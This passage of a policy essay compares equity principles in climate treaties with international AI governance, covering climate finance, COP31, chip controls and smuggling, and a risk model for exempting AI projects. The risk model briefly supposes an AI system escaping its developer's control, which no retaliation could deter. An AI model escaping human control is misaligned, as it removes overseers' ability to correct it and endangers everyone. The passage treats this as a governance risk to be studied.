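The first two are easy to confuse, since the countries that emitted most are often the ones that grew rich. Ukraine and Switzerland show the difference. Ukraine's factories burned a great deal of coal in Soviet times, so it scores high on historical responsibility, but it has little wealth. Switzerland has small cumulative emissions and almost no coal industry, but it prospered by trading with and banking for countries with large emissions and coal industries.

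The usual objection to historical responsibility, that a factory owner in 1880 could not have known about global warming, matters less every year. More than half of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels has been emitted since 1990, when governments were already negotiating about it. The objection that most early emitters are dead also seems weaker for states than for individuals. Governments still repay their predecessors' bonds and honour their treaties, so it would be odd if only their environmental obligations lapsed.

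How much each country owes depends on whether duties are based on current national emissions, emissions per person or cumulative emissions. Gratton (2026), in *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025*, reports that China produced 29.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases that year, the United States 11.1 per cent and India 8.3 per cent. By current national emissions, China therefore has the heaviest burden. Per person, the same data give about 17 tonnes for an American, 11 for a Chinese citizen and 3 for an Indian, against a world average of 6.6. By that measure, the United States has the heaviest burden of the three and India has nothing to cut. The United States also leads in cumulative fossil emissions, with roughly a quarter of the total.

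The right to development usually comes with an income threshold. Greenhouse Development Rights, a scheme by Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou and Sivan Kartha, exempts each person's first $7,500 of annual income and counts the rest toward their country's duty. A wealthy family in Mumbai therefore adds to India's duty, while a poor family in Mississippi adds nothing to America's. The scheme accounts for rich people in poor countries, but no treaty has adopted it.

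Henry Shue, an American philosopher, gave the best-known argument for such a threshold in "Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions" (1993). He argued that a tonne of greenhouse gas from a family's rice field differs morally from a tonne from a weekend drive, even though both warm the planet equally, because the family cannot do without the rice. He objected to plans that would treat all emissions as interchangeable and look for the cheapest cuts anywhere. Those cuts might well be in poor farmers' fields, since poor people will accept little money to give things up. Shue thought it unfair to ask some people to surrender necessities so that others can keep luxuries, even if that lowers the total cost.

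The line between subsistence and luxury is hard to draw. Air conditioning seems a luxury in Oslo but a matter of survival in Delhi in June. The line also shifts with technology. Shue later stressed that people need energy rather than emissions, and a village with affordable solar power needs no allowance to burn coal. When clean energy is cheap, poor countries still have an equity claim, but it becomes a claim to equipment and the money to buy it rather than a claim to pollute.

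All this assumes that everyone shares one limited atmosphere. Carbon dioxide mixes across the globe and much of it stays in the air for centuries, so warming rises roughly in proportion to the total ever emitted. The central estimate of the UN's scientific panel is 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. A limit on warming therefore implies a limit on total emissions, which scientists call a carbon budget. If 800 billion tonnes of that budget remained, an equal split among 8.2 billion people would give each person about 98 tonnes. At today's rates of fossil emissions, an average American would use that up in seven years and an average Indian in about 45.

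Without such a budget, most of the five grounds would lose their force. Britain's Victorian coal emissions would have taken nothing from anyone in Bangladesh. There would be no shares to equalise and no limit to protect development from. Ability to pay depends on the budget least, because it requires only a common cost. Anyone who applies these grounds to another technology would first have to show what limited resource its users are depleting.

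### Emissions and warming since 1992

In 1992 the world emitted about 22.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, roughly 70 per cent more. That is 0.4 per cent less than in 2025, partly because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies. The project's researchers do not think clean energy is growing fast enough for a lasting decline. Total greenhouse gas emissions set a record in 2025.

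The countries that were meant to lead did so unevenly. The European Union has cut its emissions by more than a third since 1990. The United States was supposed to return its emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, but in that year they were more than a tenth above it.

Projected warming is more encouraging. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme expected 3 to 3.5°C by the end of the century. The programme's October 2026 report projects 2.8°C on the current path and 2.6°C if countries keep all their promises, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). The agreement's goal is well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C, and UN officials now concede that the world will pass 1.5°C. It is hard to say how much of the improvement Paris caused, since solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same years, partly because of subsidies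 in Germany and China that began before 2015. The small gap between 2.8 and 2.6°C may mean that governments are living up to modest pledges, or that they pledged little beyond what they were going to do anyway.

### The hundred-billion-dollar promise

Rich countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They met the goal two years late. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, keeps the official count. Its *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) puts the total at $115.9 billion in 2022, $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024.

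Analysts disagree about what the 2024 figure means. Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, tried to trace the money from promise to payment. They first set aside $35.1 billion of export credits and private investment, for which nobody publishes payment records. Of the remaining $101.6 billion, they could not find $11.9 billion in the donors' own project records, and donors had committed $29.2 billion more than they paid out that year. Subtracting both amounts left $60.4 billion. About half of the unpaid commitments are probably just late, since infrastructure money is paid out years after a government signs for it. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) goes further, counting only the part of each loan that amounts to a gift and discounting projects with a doubtful link to climate.

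| Measure of climate finance in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Everything that counts towards the goal (OECD) | $136.7 billion |
| Public money, without export credits | $101.6 billion |
| Payments that researchers could trace (Rivera and colleagues) | $60.4 billion |
| Value as a gift (Oxfam) | $33–45 billion |

The OECD has the better case on whether donors kept their word, because the 2009 promise was to "mobilise" money from public and private sources, and loans qualify. Whether they paid what they owed depends on why they owed it. If rich countries are compensating others for damage, a loan at market rates does not count, and Oxfam finds that 65 per cent of the public money in 2024 came as loans. If the purpose is development, a loan that builds a profitable solar farm can still do a lot of good. The parties never agreed on the purpose, so both sides can keep citing accurate figures without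 settling the dispute.

On either view, little of the money reaches the poorest countries. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7 per cent of the total. Lenders prefer large projects in countries that can repay. Rivera and colleagues found that one high-speed railway in India accounted for more climate finance than all the small off-grid solar projects in developing countries combined.

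In 2024 the parties set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, from a wider range of sources. Reaching it from $136.7 billion requires growth of a little over 7 per cent a year. But new pledges from donors have fallen. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, counts $11.7 billion a year in new public pledges from donor governments, down from around $40 billion. Five countries have made pledges, and Britain is the only major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan may still announce theirs, and pledges of this kind cover only about a third of climate finance, so actual payments should fall by less than 70 per cent.

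### Loss, damage and the law

Negotiators use the term "loss and damage" for harm that occurs despite every effort to cut emissions and adapt, such as the loss of an island's farmland to rising seas. For decades, rich governments resisted paying for it because payment would look like an admission of guilt. They accepted an article on the subject in Paris but insisted on an accompanying decision stating that the article gives no basis for liability or compensation.

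Countries agreed to create a fund for climate loss and damage in 2022 and opened it a year later. Of all the promises in the climate regime, the fund comes closest to payment for historical responsibility, but it has the least money behind it. By 2025 donors had pledged less than $800 million in total. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino had estimated that residual damage in developing countries could reach $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) links to an analysis of a $20 million claim by Nepal, which would cover 0.7 per cent of the cost of the country's floods.

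Small island states have meanwhile turned to the courts. After a campaign led by Vanuatu, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which the court gave in July 2025. The judges held unanimously that states have legal duties to protect the climate, both under the climate treaties and under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined those treaties. A government is not entirely free to set its own Paris pledge, which must reflect its highest possible ambition. A state that breaches its duties may owe reparation, but the claimant must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its own loss.

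The court also used differentiated responsibilities to interpret these duties. It expects more care from states with greater means, and it noted that a country's status as developed or developing can change. The opinion is not binding, and causation will be difficult to prove because nearly 200 countries have contributed to the same warming. So far, the opinion has mainly given domestic judges a source to cite. According to Galvao Ferreira, a growing number of them were already asking whether governments were doing their "fair share", which the Paris Agreement leaves each government to decide for itself.

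### The American exit and the failure at Antalya

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the UNFCCC in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). On the court's reading, it would still have duties under customary law after leaving both. The UN Environment Programme report's lead author expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100. That is small for the second-largest emitter, but the departure also removes one of the five countries that have dominated climate finance.

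The 31st conference of the parties, COP31, ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026, two days late and without adopting its main political text. The draft "Antalya pact" reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal. It also aimed for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035, but did not explicitly mention a transition away from fossil fuels (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). Carbon Brief reports that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft in the final hours. Many developing countries were unhappy that the conference had also failed to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

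In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026), who write for a network that usually sides with developing countries, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out. They say many developing countries would have accepted the text even though it was weak on finance. This is probably a fair account of the last night. But vulnerable countries were among those that refused the text, so the split was not the old one between rich and poor countries. Islands that may disappear have more to gain from an end to coal than from solidarity with countries that mine it.

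The conference agreed on 36 agenda items, according to its presidency's count, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. In one of them, the parties confirmed that developing countries will keep a majority on the 17-member board of the Adaptation Fund. But they could not agree on guidance about what national pledges should contain, and postponed it to the next session. Without common features, the pledges are hard to compare and even harder to judge for fairness.

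### Whether differentiation weakened the regime

Critics argue that differentiation ruined the regime's chances at the start. Kyoto set no binding targets for the countries whose emissions were about to grow fastest, and China alone accounts for more than half of the world's increase since 1992. The exemption also gave American senators a reason to refuse ratification, so the treaty lost the United States, then the largest emitter. Its binding targets therefore covered a shrinking share of global emissions.

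Defenders reply that poorer countries would not have joined on any other terms. In 1992 the average Indian emitted less than a tonne of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, and the average American about 20. No Indian government could have defended equal cuts to its voters. The convention's nearly universal membership, which defenders often cite, is weak evidence for their claim, because a treaty that requires little of a country is easy to join. The later record is better evidence. Large developing countries refused binding caps in 1995 and again in 2009, when $100 billion a year was on offer, and then nearly all of them made pledges in Paris once they could set their own targets.

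Paris dropped the two lists for emissions and asked every country for a pledge, which met much of the Senate's objection to Kyoto. The United States has still left the agreement twice. The exemption of developing countries may have been the strongest argument against Kyoto in Washington, but removing it was not enough to keep the country in.

The lists themselves are harder to defend. The convention set no income level or date at which a country would move from one group to the other, so Singapore, South Korea and Qatar still count as developing countries under it, while Ukraine is still in Annex I. China also counts as a developing country, though it now emits more than two and a half times as much as the United States. Countries with lighter duties had good reason to keep them, and they could veto a change.

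So the critics seem right about the lists but wrong about the principle. The 1987 ozone treaty also gave poorer countries an easier start, but it set a date for their own limits to begin, which Kyoto did not. Such a date might have been impossible to agree on in 1997, because a government that accepts a future limit must trust that the promised help will arrive first, and rich countries had by then done little to earn that trust.

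## Whether AI's dangers and supply chain resemble bombs or carbon

Whether the nuclear or the climate bargain suits AI better depends partly on how AI could do harm and how easily one government can keep another from getting it. Proposals about catastrophic risk draw mostly on nuclear precedents. Critics reply that AI is too different from a bomb for the comparison to be useful.

### What an analogy can show

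*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. Using the analogy as a blueprint demands the closest fit. Some writers, for instance, want an agency to inspect data centres as the IAEA inspects reactors. Most of the works that consider such a blueprint also stress how poorly it fits AI. Software is harder to track than uranium, private companies lead the research, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has convinced governments that the danger is real.

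Hatz argues that a comparison that fails as a blueprint can still be useful, for example as a source of concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, rival states would deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with one of a patent race and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

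Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, states would have handed uranium and all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it freezes one country's lead. The draft superintelligence agreement could face the same objection, because it would stop everyone while American companies are ahead.

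The same failed plan also makes a similar idea for AI harder to dismiss as naive, because serious people once proposed giving up a national monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control and sketched an "NPT+", which would combine a limited spread of advanced AI with norms of use and benefit sharing.

Hatz argues persuasively that these uses don't require close resemblance. But the review covers only works that engage closely with nuclear history and draw recommendations from it, so it mostly includes people who already found the comparison useful. A widely used analogy also doesn't necessarily lead to good policy. Climate agreements can serve the same purposes, and Kyoto is a useful warning even to someone who would never copy it.

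AI must resemble the nuclear or climate case more closely to justify borrowing its equity claims than to justify borrowing its concepts or warnings. A state that wants compensation, as in the nuclear model, has to show that it is giving up something comparable to nuclear weapons. A state that wants a lighter burden, as in the climate model, has to show that others have used up a resource it shares with them.

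### Harm that adds up and harm from a single project

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate is one, and so is a world without smallpox. Scott Barrett, an economist, sorted such goods by how countries supply them in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). For a "summation" good, only the total of all contributions matters. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. For a "weakest link" good, the outcome depends on whoever contributes least. A disease that survives in one country is not eradicated. (A third type, "best shot" goods such as a new vaccine, needs only one capable supplier.)

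*Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), a review of Barrett's later book on the subject, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much. A climate agreement could exempt both with almost no effect on the climate, but a polio campaign that exempted them could fail completely.

Many of AI's harms add up as emissions do. A thousand firms whose chatbots mislead customers do roughly a thousand times the harm of one. Superintelligence would instead be a weakest-link problem if a single project could cause a global catastrophe. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) assumes that superintelligent systems built without adequate safety measures would endanger every country, including those that refrained from building them. Someone who rejects this assumption has much less reason to want universal restraint.

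Smallpox eradication is an encouraging precedent for weakest-link cooperation, but AI lacks the feature that helped it most, a strong incentive for the last country to take part. Eradication cost about $100 million more than ordinary control and brought benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. Poor countries gained mainly from the lives saved, and rich countries from no longer having to vaccinate. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, because it could then stop vaccinating too. The last country still free to build superintelligence would have a reason to stay out of an agreement, because it would be the only one with the technology. Restraint on AI may need every country to take part, as eradication did, yet give each one a reason to defect, as pollution control does.

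A simple model can show how much exemptions matter. Suppose ten projects each have an independent probability *p* of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that none does is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. An agreement then stops eight projects and exempts two.

| Risk per project | Total risk with ten projects | With two exempt projects | With one exempt project |
|---|---|---|---|
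| 1% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 19.0% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 75.0% | 50.0% |

If each project carries a 1 per cent risk of global catastrophe, the agreement removes about four-fifths of the total risk. Stopping any one project lowers the total by about one percentage point, so the risk adds up much like carbon emissions. Negotiators could exempt a couple of countries on grounds of fairness and still achieve most of what they wanted. These exemptions wouldn't defeat the agreement's purpose, but they would leave a 2 per cent chance of global catastrophe, which is still appalling.

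If ten projects each have an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping eight of them removes only a quarter of the total risk. Stopping the first lowers the total by a tenth of a percentage point, while stopping the last lowers it by fifty points. Exemptions like Kyoto's would therefore leave most of the risk in place, and the nuclear aim of stopping every additional builder makes much more sense here.

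But the NPT, too, exempts the five states that already had the bomb. The world has survived this so far because governments control their warheads and fear retaliation. Fear of retaliation would not restrain an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. If each project is as dangerous as assumed in the bottom row, an AI agreement would have to extend the NPT's ban on new builders to existing ones.

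Nobody can measure *p*. Many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, but this figure doesn't show which row applies. It could mean a risk of about 1 per cent from each of ten independent projects, or 10 per cent from the single project that succeeds first.

The model also assumes that all projects are equally risky, that their risks are independent, that stopping some does not change the others, and that *p* covers the whole life of the agreement. Changing these assumptions mostly makes exemptions look worse. If *p* is instead 1 per cent a year, two exempt projects that run for thirty years carry a combined risk of about 45 per cent. An exemption that seems harmless in a five-year agreement could therefore undermine one that lasts decades.

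The assumption that the projects' risks are independent is also doubtful, because developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. If the risks were perfectly correlated, so that either every project would fail or none would, the total risk would be *p* with ten projects or with two. Stopping eight would then not reduce the total risk, even if *p* were 1 per cent. The real risks presumably fall somewhere between independence and perfect correlation.

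Developers with fewer rivals might take more time over safety, which would lower *p* for the projects that remain and strengthen the case for exemptions. But Stafford and colleagues found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous, and the two exempt projects might well be closely matched if they were the American and Chinese leaders.

Projects could also move to exempt countries. Barrett describes how countries that limit pollution raise their own industry's costs, so polluting production grows elsewhere. If four of the eight stopped projects reopened this way, six would be running. At 1 per cent each, the total risk would be 5.9 per cent, and the agreement would lose about half its benefit. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* reports that most states already hesitate to regulate AI strictly for fear of driving innovation elsewhere.

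An AI project is easier to move than a steelworks, because a developer can rent chips abroad without moving its staff. American export rules have adapted. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that a further rule in November 2026 closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. An agreement could likewise apply its limits to companies as well as places.

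The ozone treaty dealt with relocation by restricting trade with countries that stayed out and, from 1990, paying developing countries for the agreed extra cost of complying. Anomaly adds that its task was easier than Kyoto's because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals it banned. For AI, the closest equivalent is the models that already exist. The better they meet ordinary needs, the less a country gains by hosting a banned project.

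### Uranium, chips and coal

Governments can enforce restraint by withholding an ingredient only if few others can supply it. This wouldn't work for fossil fuels, because dozens of countries produce them and anyone can burn them in simple equipment. The climate agreements have never tried to deny a country coal. Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction, has fairly few suppliers because making it takes a large and conspicuous industry. AI has two main ingredients to control, chips and finished models, and they differ greatly in this respect.

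| Ingredient | Who can supply it | How easily inspectors can find it | Main way around denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | States with enrichment or plutonium plants | Fairly easily, through radiation and material accounting | Secret plants |
| Advanced chips | A few companies in a few countries | Easily in large data centres, poorly in small ones | Smuggling, renting abroad, domestic production |
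| Model weights | Anyone with a copy | Hardly at all | Copying |
| Fossil fuels | Dozens of countries | Easily, through fuel statistics | None needed |

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated too, though less so than their manufacture. The research group Epoch AI used customs records to trace where the chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China. By the end of 2025, five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's total.

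China is trying to replace American chips with its own. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that domestic producers now supply more than half of the Chinese market, but the most demanding training still depends on Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's flagship has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Huawei's total output has about one twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030, mainly because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China.

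Smuggling has been a larger source. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. It combines two estimates. One, based on chips diverted from legal supply chains, is about 530,000, and the other, based on the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales, is about 700,000. The two are fairly close, but the first depends on a guess, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

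Customs data also suggest that servers are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Most of that gap can be explained without smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first shipped them. The data also include ordinary servers. Average prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

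By nuclear standards, leaks on this scale would be a disaster. Epoch AI's central estimate comes to about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, and 3 per cent of the world's roughly 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium would be enough for more than a thousand bombs. A leak of chips does less immediate damage, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them working together. Still, 660,000 chips would be enough for several such runs, or for about 41,000 clusters at the sixteen-chip threshold in the draft superintelligence agreement.

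Stricter enforcement would give the United States more time. Rhodium Group estimates that strong controls on smuggling, foreign rental and licensed sales would widen America's 2027 lead over China in computing power from sixfold to twelvefold. After that, the lead depends mostly on Chinese factories. By 2030 it could be seventeenfold if they struggle or fivefold if they do well.

Finished models are much harder to withhold than chips, since nobody can recall published weights. Even when a model's weights stay secret, other developers can copy some of its ability through distillation, which means training a new model on its outputs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as the three ways Chinese companies stayed close to the leading American models, and describes how Washington and the American developers moved to block all three in November 2026. Distillation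 seems the hardest of the three to stop, because a company that sells a model's answers cannot easily control what customers do with them.

Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. They still favour controlling hardware because data and algorithms are even harder to control. That seems right for models nobody has trained yet. Once a dangerous model is in circulation, controlling chips can limit how widely people run it, but cannot stop anyone who already has enough hardware.

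### Three objections to the nuclear model

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the security analyst Lauren Kahn think the whole approach is mistaken. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they argue that AI is much more general than nuclear technology, that governments can't reliably withhold any of its inputs, and that its strategic value rises by degrees.

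They point out that AI has uses in almost every sector, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. AI is not itself a weapon, though it might help someone make one. A physics doctorate might too, and governments don't regulate doctorates like weapons.

This is a good argument against non-proliferation rules for AI in general. It is weaker against limits on frontier training alone, which would leave most existing uses untouched. The comparison with doctorates also fails, because a university takes years to train one physicist, whereas anyone can copy a model in hours. Less than a year after the article appeared, Anthropic was withholding Mythos because of its skill at finding security flaws. That decision proves little about biological or nuclear weapons, but it shows that a general-purpose model can be dangerous enough for its developer to hold it back.

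Restraint does require countries to give up more when a technology has many uses. A country that gives up the bomb loses very little that its hospitals or factories could use. Giving up a more capable AI model might mean forgoing better medicine as well as better cyberattacks, because nobody can split the model into a safe part and a dangerous part. Countries will therefore want more in return than the NPT offered.

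Horowitz and Kahn's second objection is about supply. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. In their view, plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition because nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in few places. They argue that chips do not meet it because smugglers move them, China will eventually make good ones, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.

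They are right about chips but overstate how easily uranium can be controlled. Uranium ore is fairly common. Enrichment plants are scarce, but the knowledge of how to build them has spread. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a European company, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nuclear controls have mostly delayed determined governments and raised their costs. Chip controls do the same, though the delay is probably shorter.

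Governments can also use the supply chain for more than denial. An export cartel tries to keep chips away from a rival, but under an agreement that the rival has joined, the rival can keep its chips as long as inspectors know where they are. China's growing output would defeat a cartel, but not necessarily an agreement that also counts chips at Chinese factories. Smuggling harms both, because smuggled chips are missing from any count. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, thinks that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

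Their remaining objection is that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb transforms its position. AI is more like engines or electricity, in that a better version gives a somewhat greater advantage. Without a single threshold, it is not obvious where a non-proliferation agreement for AI should set its limit.

Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. The dispute has since become more pressing, and Rhodium Group identifies it as the central question in American chip policy: whether the leader will gain a decisive advantage when AI can build its own successors without human help, or whether the effects will arrive gradually. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect a decisive advantage, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen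 Huang, expects something closer to ordinary progress.

If Huang is right, the nuclear template is much less urgent, but restraint might also be easier to maintain. A country would gain little from a small violation, and the others would have time to respond. If the advantage is instead decisive, a country that cheated successfully could win everything, so an agreement would have to prevent the first violation. Even if AI's value has no threshold, its harm can have one. Each improvement in a model's knowledge of biology may be small, but at some point the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

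As alternatives, Horowitz and Kahn recommend standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from each crash. This approach works well when harms accumulate and people survive to write rules in response. It offers little protection if a single project's first failure could be catastrophic, so their recommendation depends on each project's risk being low.

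### Parallel objections to the climate model

The climate template also has problems, the first of which is speed. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* points out that the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away, whereas some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within several years. Under the Paris Agreement, countries are due to make new pledges every five years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, or grows about a hundredfold between pledges.

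A faster timetable would solve part of this. The ozone treaty lets its members tighten existing limits without ratifying a new agreement, and AI limits could change in the same way every few months. But the climate regime also relies on feedback, in which governments measure emissions and temperatures, find that they have done too little and, at least in principle, do more. If the first clear sign that AI limits have failed is a catastrophe, governments will have no later chance to tighten them.

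Weak enforcement is a more familiar complaint. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Perlo (2025) noted in *After Paris* that the climate commitments made in the same city had failed to avert warming. Barrett explains why agreements like Kyoto struggle to punish violators. A punishment must be severe enough to matter, and the countries that impose it must be better off punishing than doing nothing. When many countries share an atmosphere, those that retaliate by polluting more mostly harm themselves.

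An AI agreement could do better, because members that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to a violator. They would lose revenue but reduce the danger to themselves, so the threat would be fairly credible. The ozone treaty had both differentiated duties and trade restrictions, which suggests that a fair agreement can also be well enforced. A violation by one of the chipmaking countries would be harder to deal with. *The Tragedy of Productivity* quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's observation that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

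Self-interest has also helped efforts to limit climate change, but it may not help restrain AI in the same way. *Notes from the other existential risk* warns against assuming that China will always obstruct agreements on AI, since it refused binding climate targets for years and now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. The warning is fair, but the solar industry grew because clean energy became profitable, and nobody has yet found a comparable way to profit from not building a powerful model.

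The most basic objection to treating AI like carbon is that AI has no agreed unit of harm. Climate negotiators can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide and divide them among countries. Training compute is the obvious substitute, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year as methods improve, and a safe medical model might use as much compute as a dangerous general one. Even hardware is hard to measure with one number. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Tradable compute permits would have the same problems.

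Most claims to a fair share of the atmosphere depend on its being a limited resource, but without a unit of measurement it is hard to say what limited resource AI developers are using up. The nearest equivalent is the total risk that governments are willing to accept. If they accepted 2 per cent and each project carried a risk of 1 per cent, two projects could go ahead, and countries could argue over them on grounds of past benefit, need or equal shares, much as they do over carbon. If each project carried a risk of 50 per cent, none could go ahead. Poorer countries could then still claim a share of the benefits of existing AI or help with the costs of a halt, but not a fair share of the right to build.

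## Access to AI as payment for restraint

A country that agrees not to build frontier AI can argue that it should at least be able to use what others have built. The NPT contains a similar exchange, in which states renounce nuclear weapons and are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Applied to AI, the argument is that the country is owed the safe uses because it has given up a valuable option and because those uses can be separated from the dangerous ones.

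The argument that states are owed access to AI in return for restraint also assumes that an agreement should not restrict its members more than its purpose requires. If the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, denying a member a medical model that endangers nobody is an unnecessary restriction. This supports a right not to be blocked from obtaining the model, but a duty to supply it, perhaps below its market price, needs a further justification. The usual one is that the states that keep advanced AI are safer because others renounced it, and should give something in return. Article IV of the NPT likewise contains both a right to peaceful technology and a duty to share it.

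Benefit sharing means giving other states access to AI systems, compute, skills or income from AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources used to make AI, the use of finished systems, and the money. It also warns that some sharing may be redundant because markets would spread the benefits anyway. In January 2025 the main American chatbots were already available in most countries. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) similarly distinguishes benefits that spread through markets from those that spread through deliberate schemes. One such scheme is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would pledge to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

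Access to AI counts as payment for restraint only if the recipient would not have received it without the agreement. A treaty that promised poor countries the right to buy a chatbot subscription would not meet this condition, because they already have that right.

### Four kinds of access

The second premise is the weaker one. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) begins with researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina who used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates. Some were known poisons, including the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted that many others would be far more toxic. A company that designs medicines needs a tool that recognises poisons so that it can avoid them, so nobody can supply a version that has only the harmless part of this knowledge.

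A supplier therefore has to supervise recipients to keep safe uses separate from dangerous ones. How well this works depends on what the supplier hands over.

| What the state receives | What it gains | Whether the supplier can cut it off | How far it helps to build dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through a provider's interface | The best models on offer, without the hardware | At once | A little, mainly through copying of outputs |
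| Open weights | A model to run and adapt at home | Only later versions | Depends on the model |
| Chips | The means to run any model it can obtain | Only new deliveries | A lot, in large numbers |
| Training capacity | General-purpose models of its own | Rented facilities, but not skills | The most |

A provider can share a model through an interface, keeping the model on its own machines while customers send requests over the internet. Emery-Xu and his co-authors point out that a model that costs millions of dollars to train may cost only a few cents per use, so a provider can serve another country cheaply. The provider can also refuse a request for help making nerve agents and keep a record of who asked.

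The same control lets the provider stop serving a whole country. According to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela in January 2025. Interface access still carries some risk, because customers can train a rival model on the answers. Once a model can do AI research, selling access to it also provides research labour to anyone who wants to build a stronger model.

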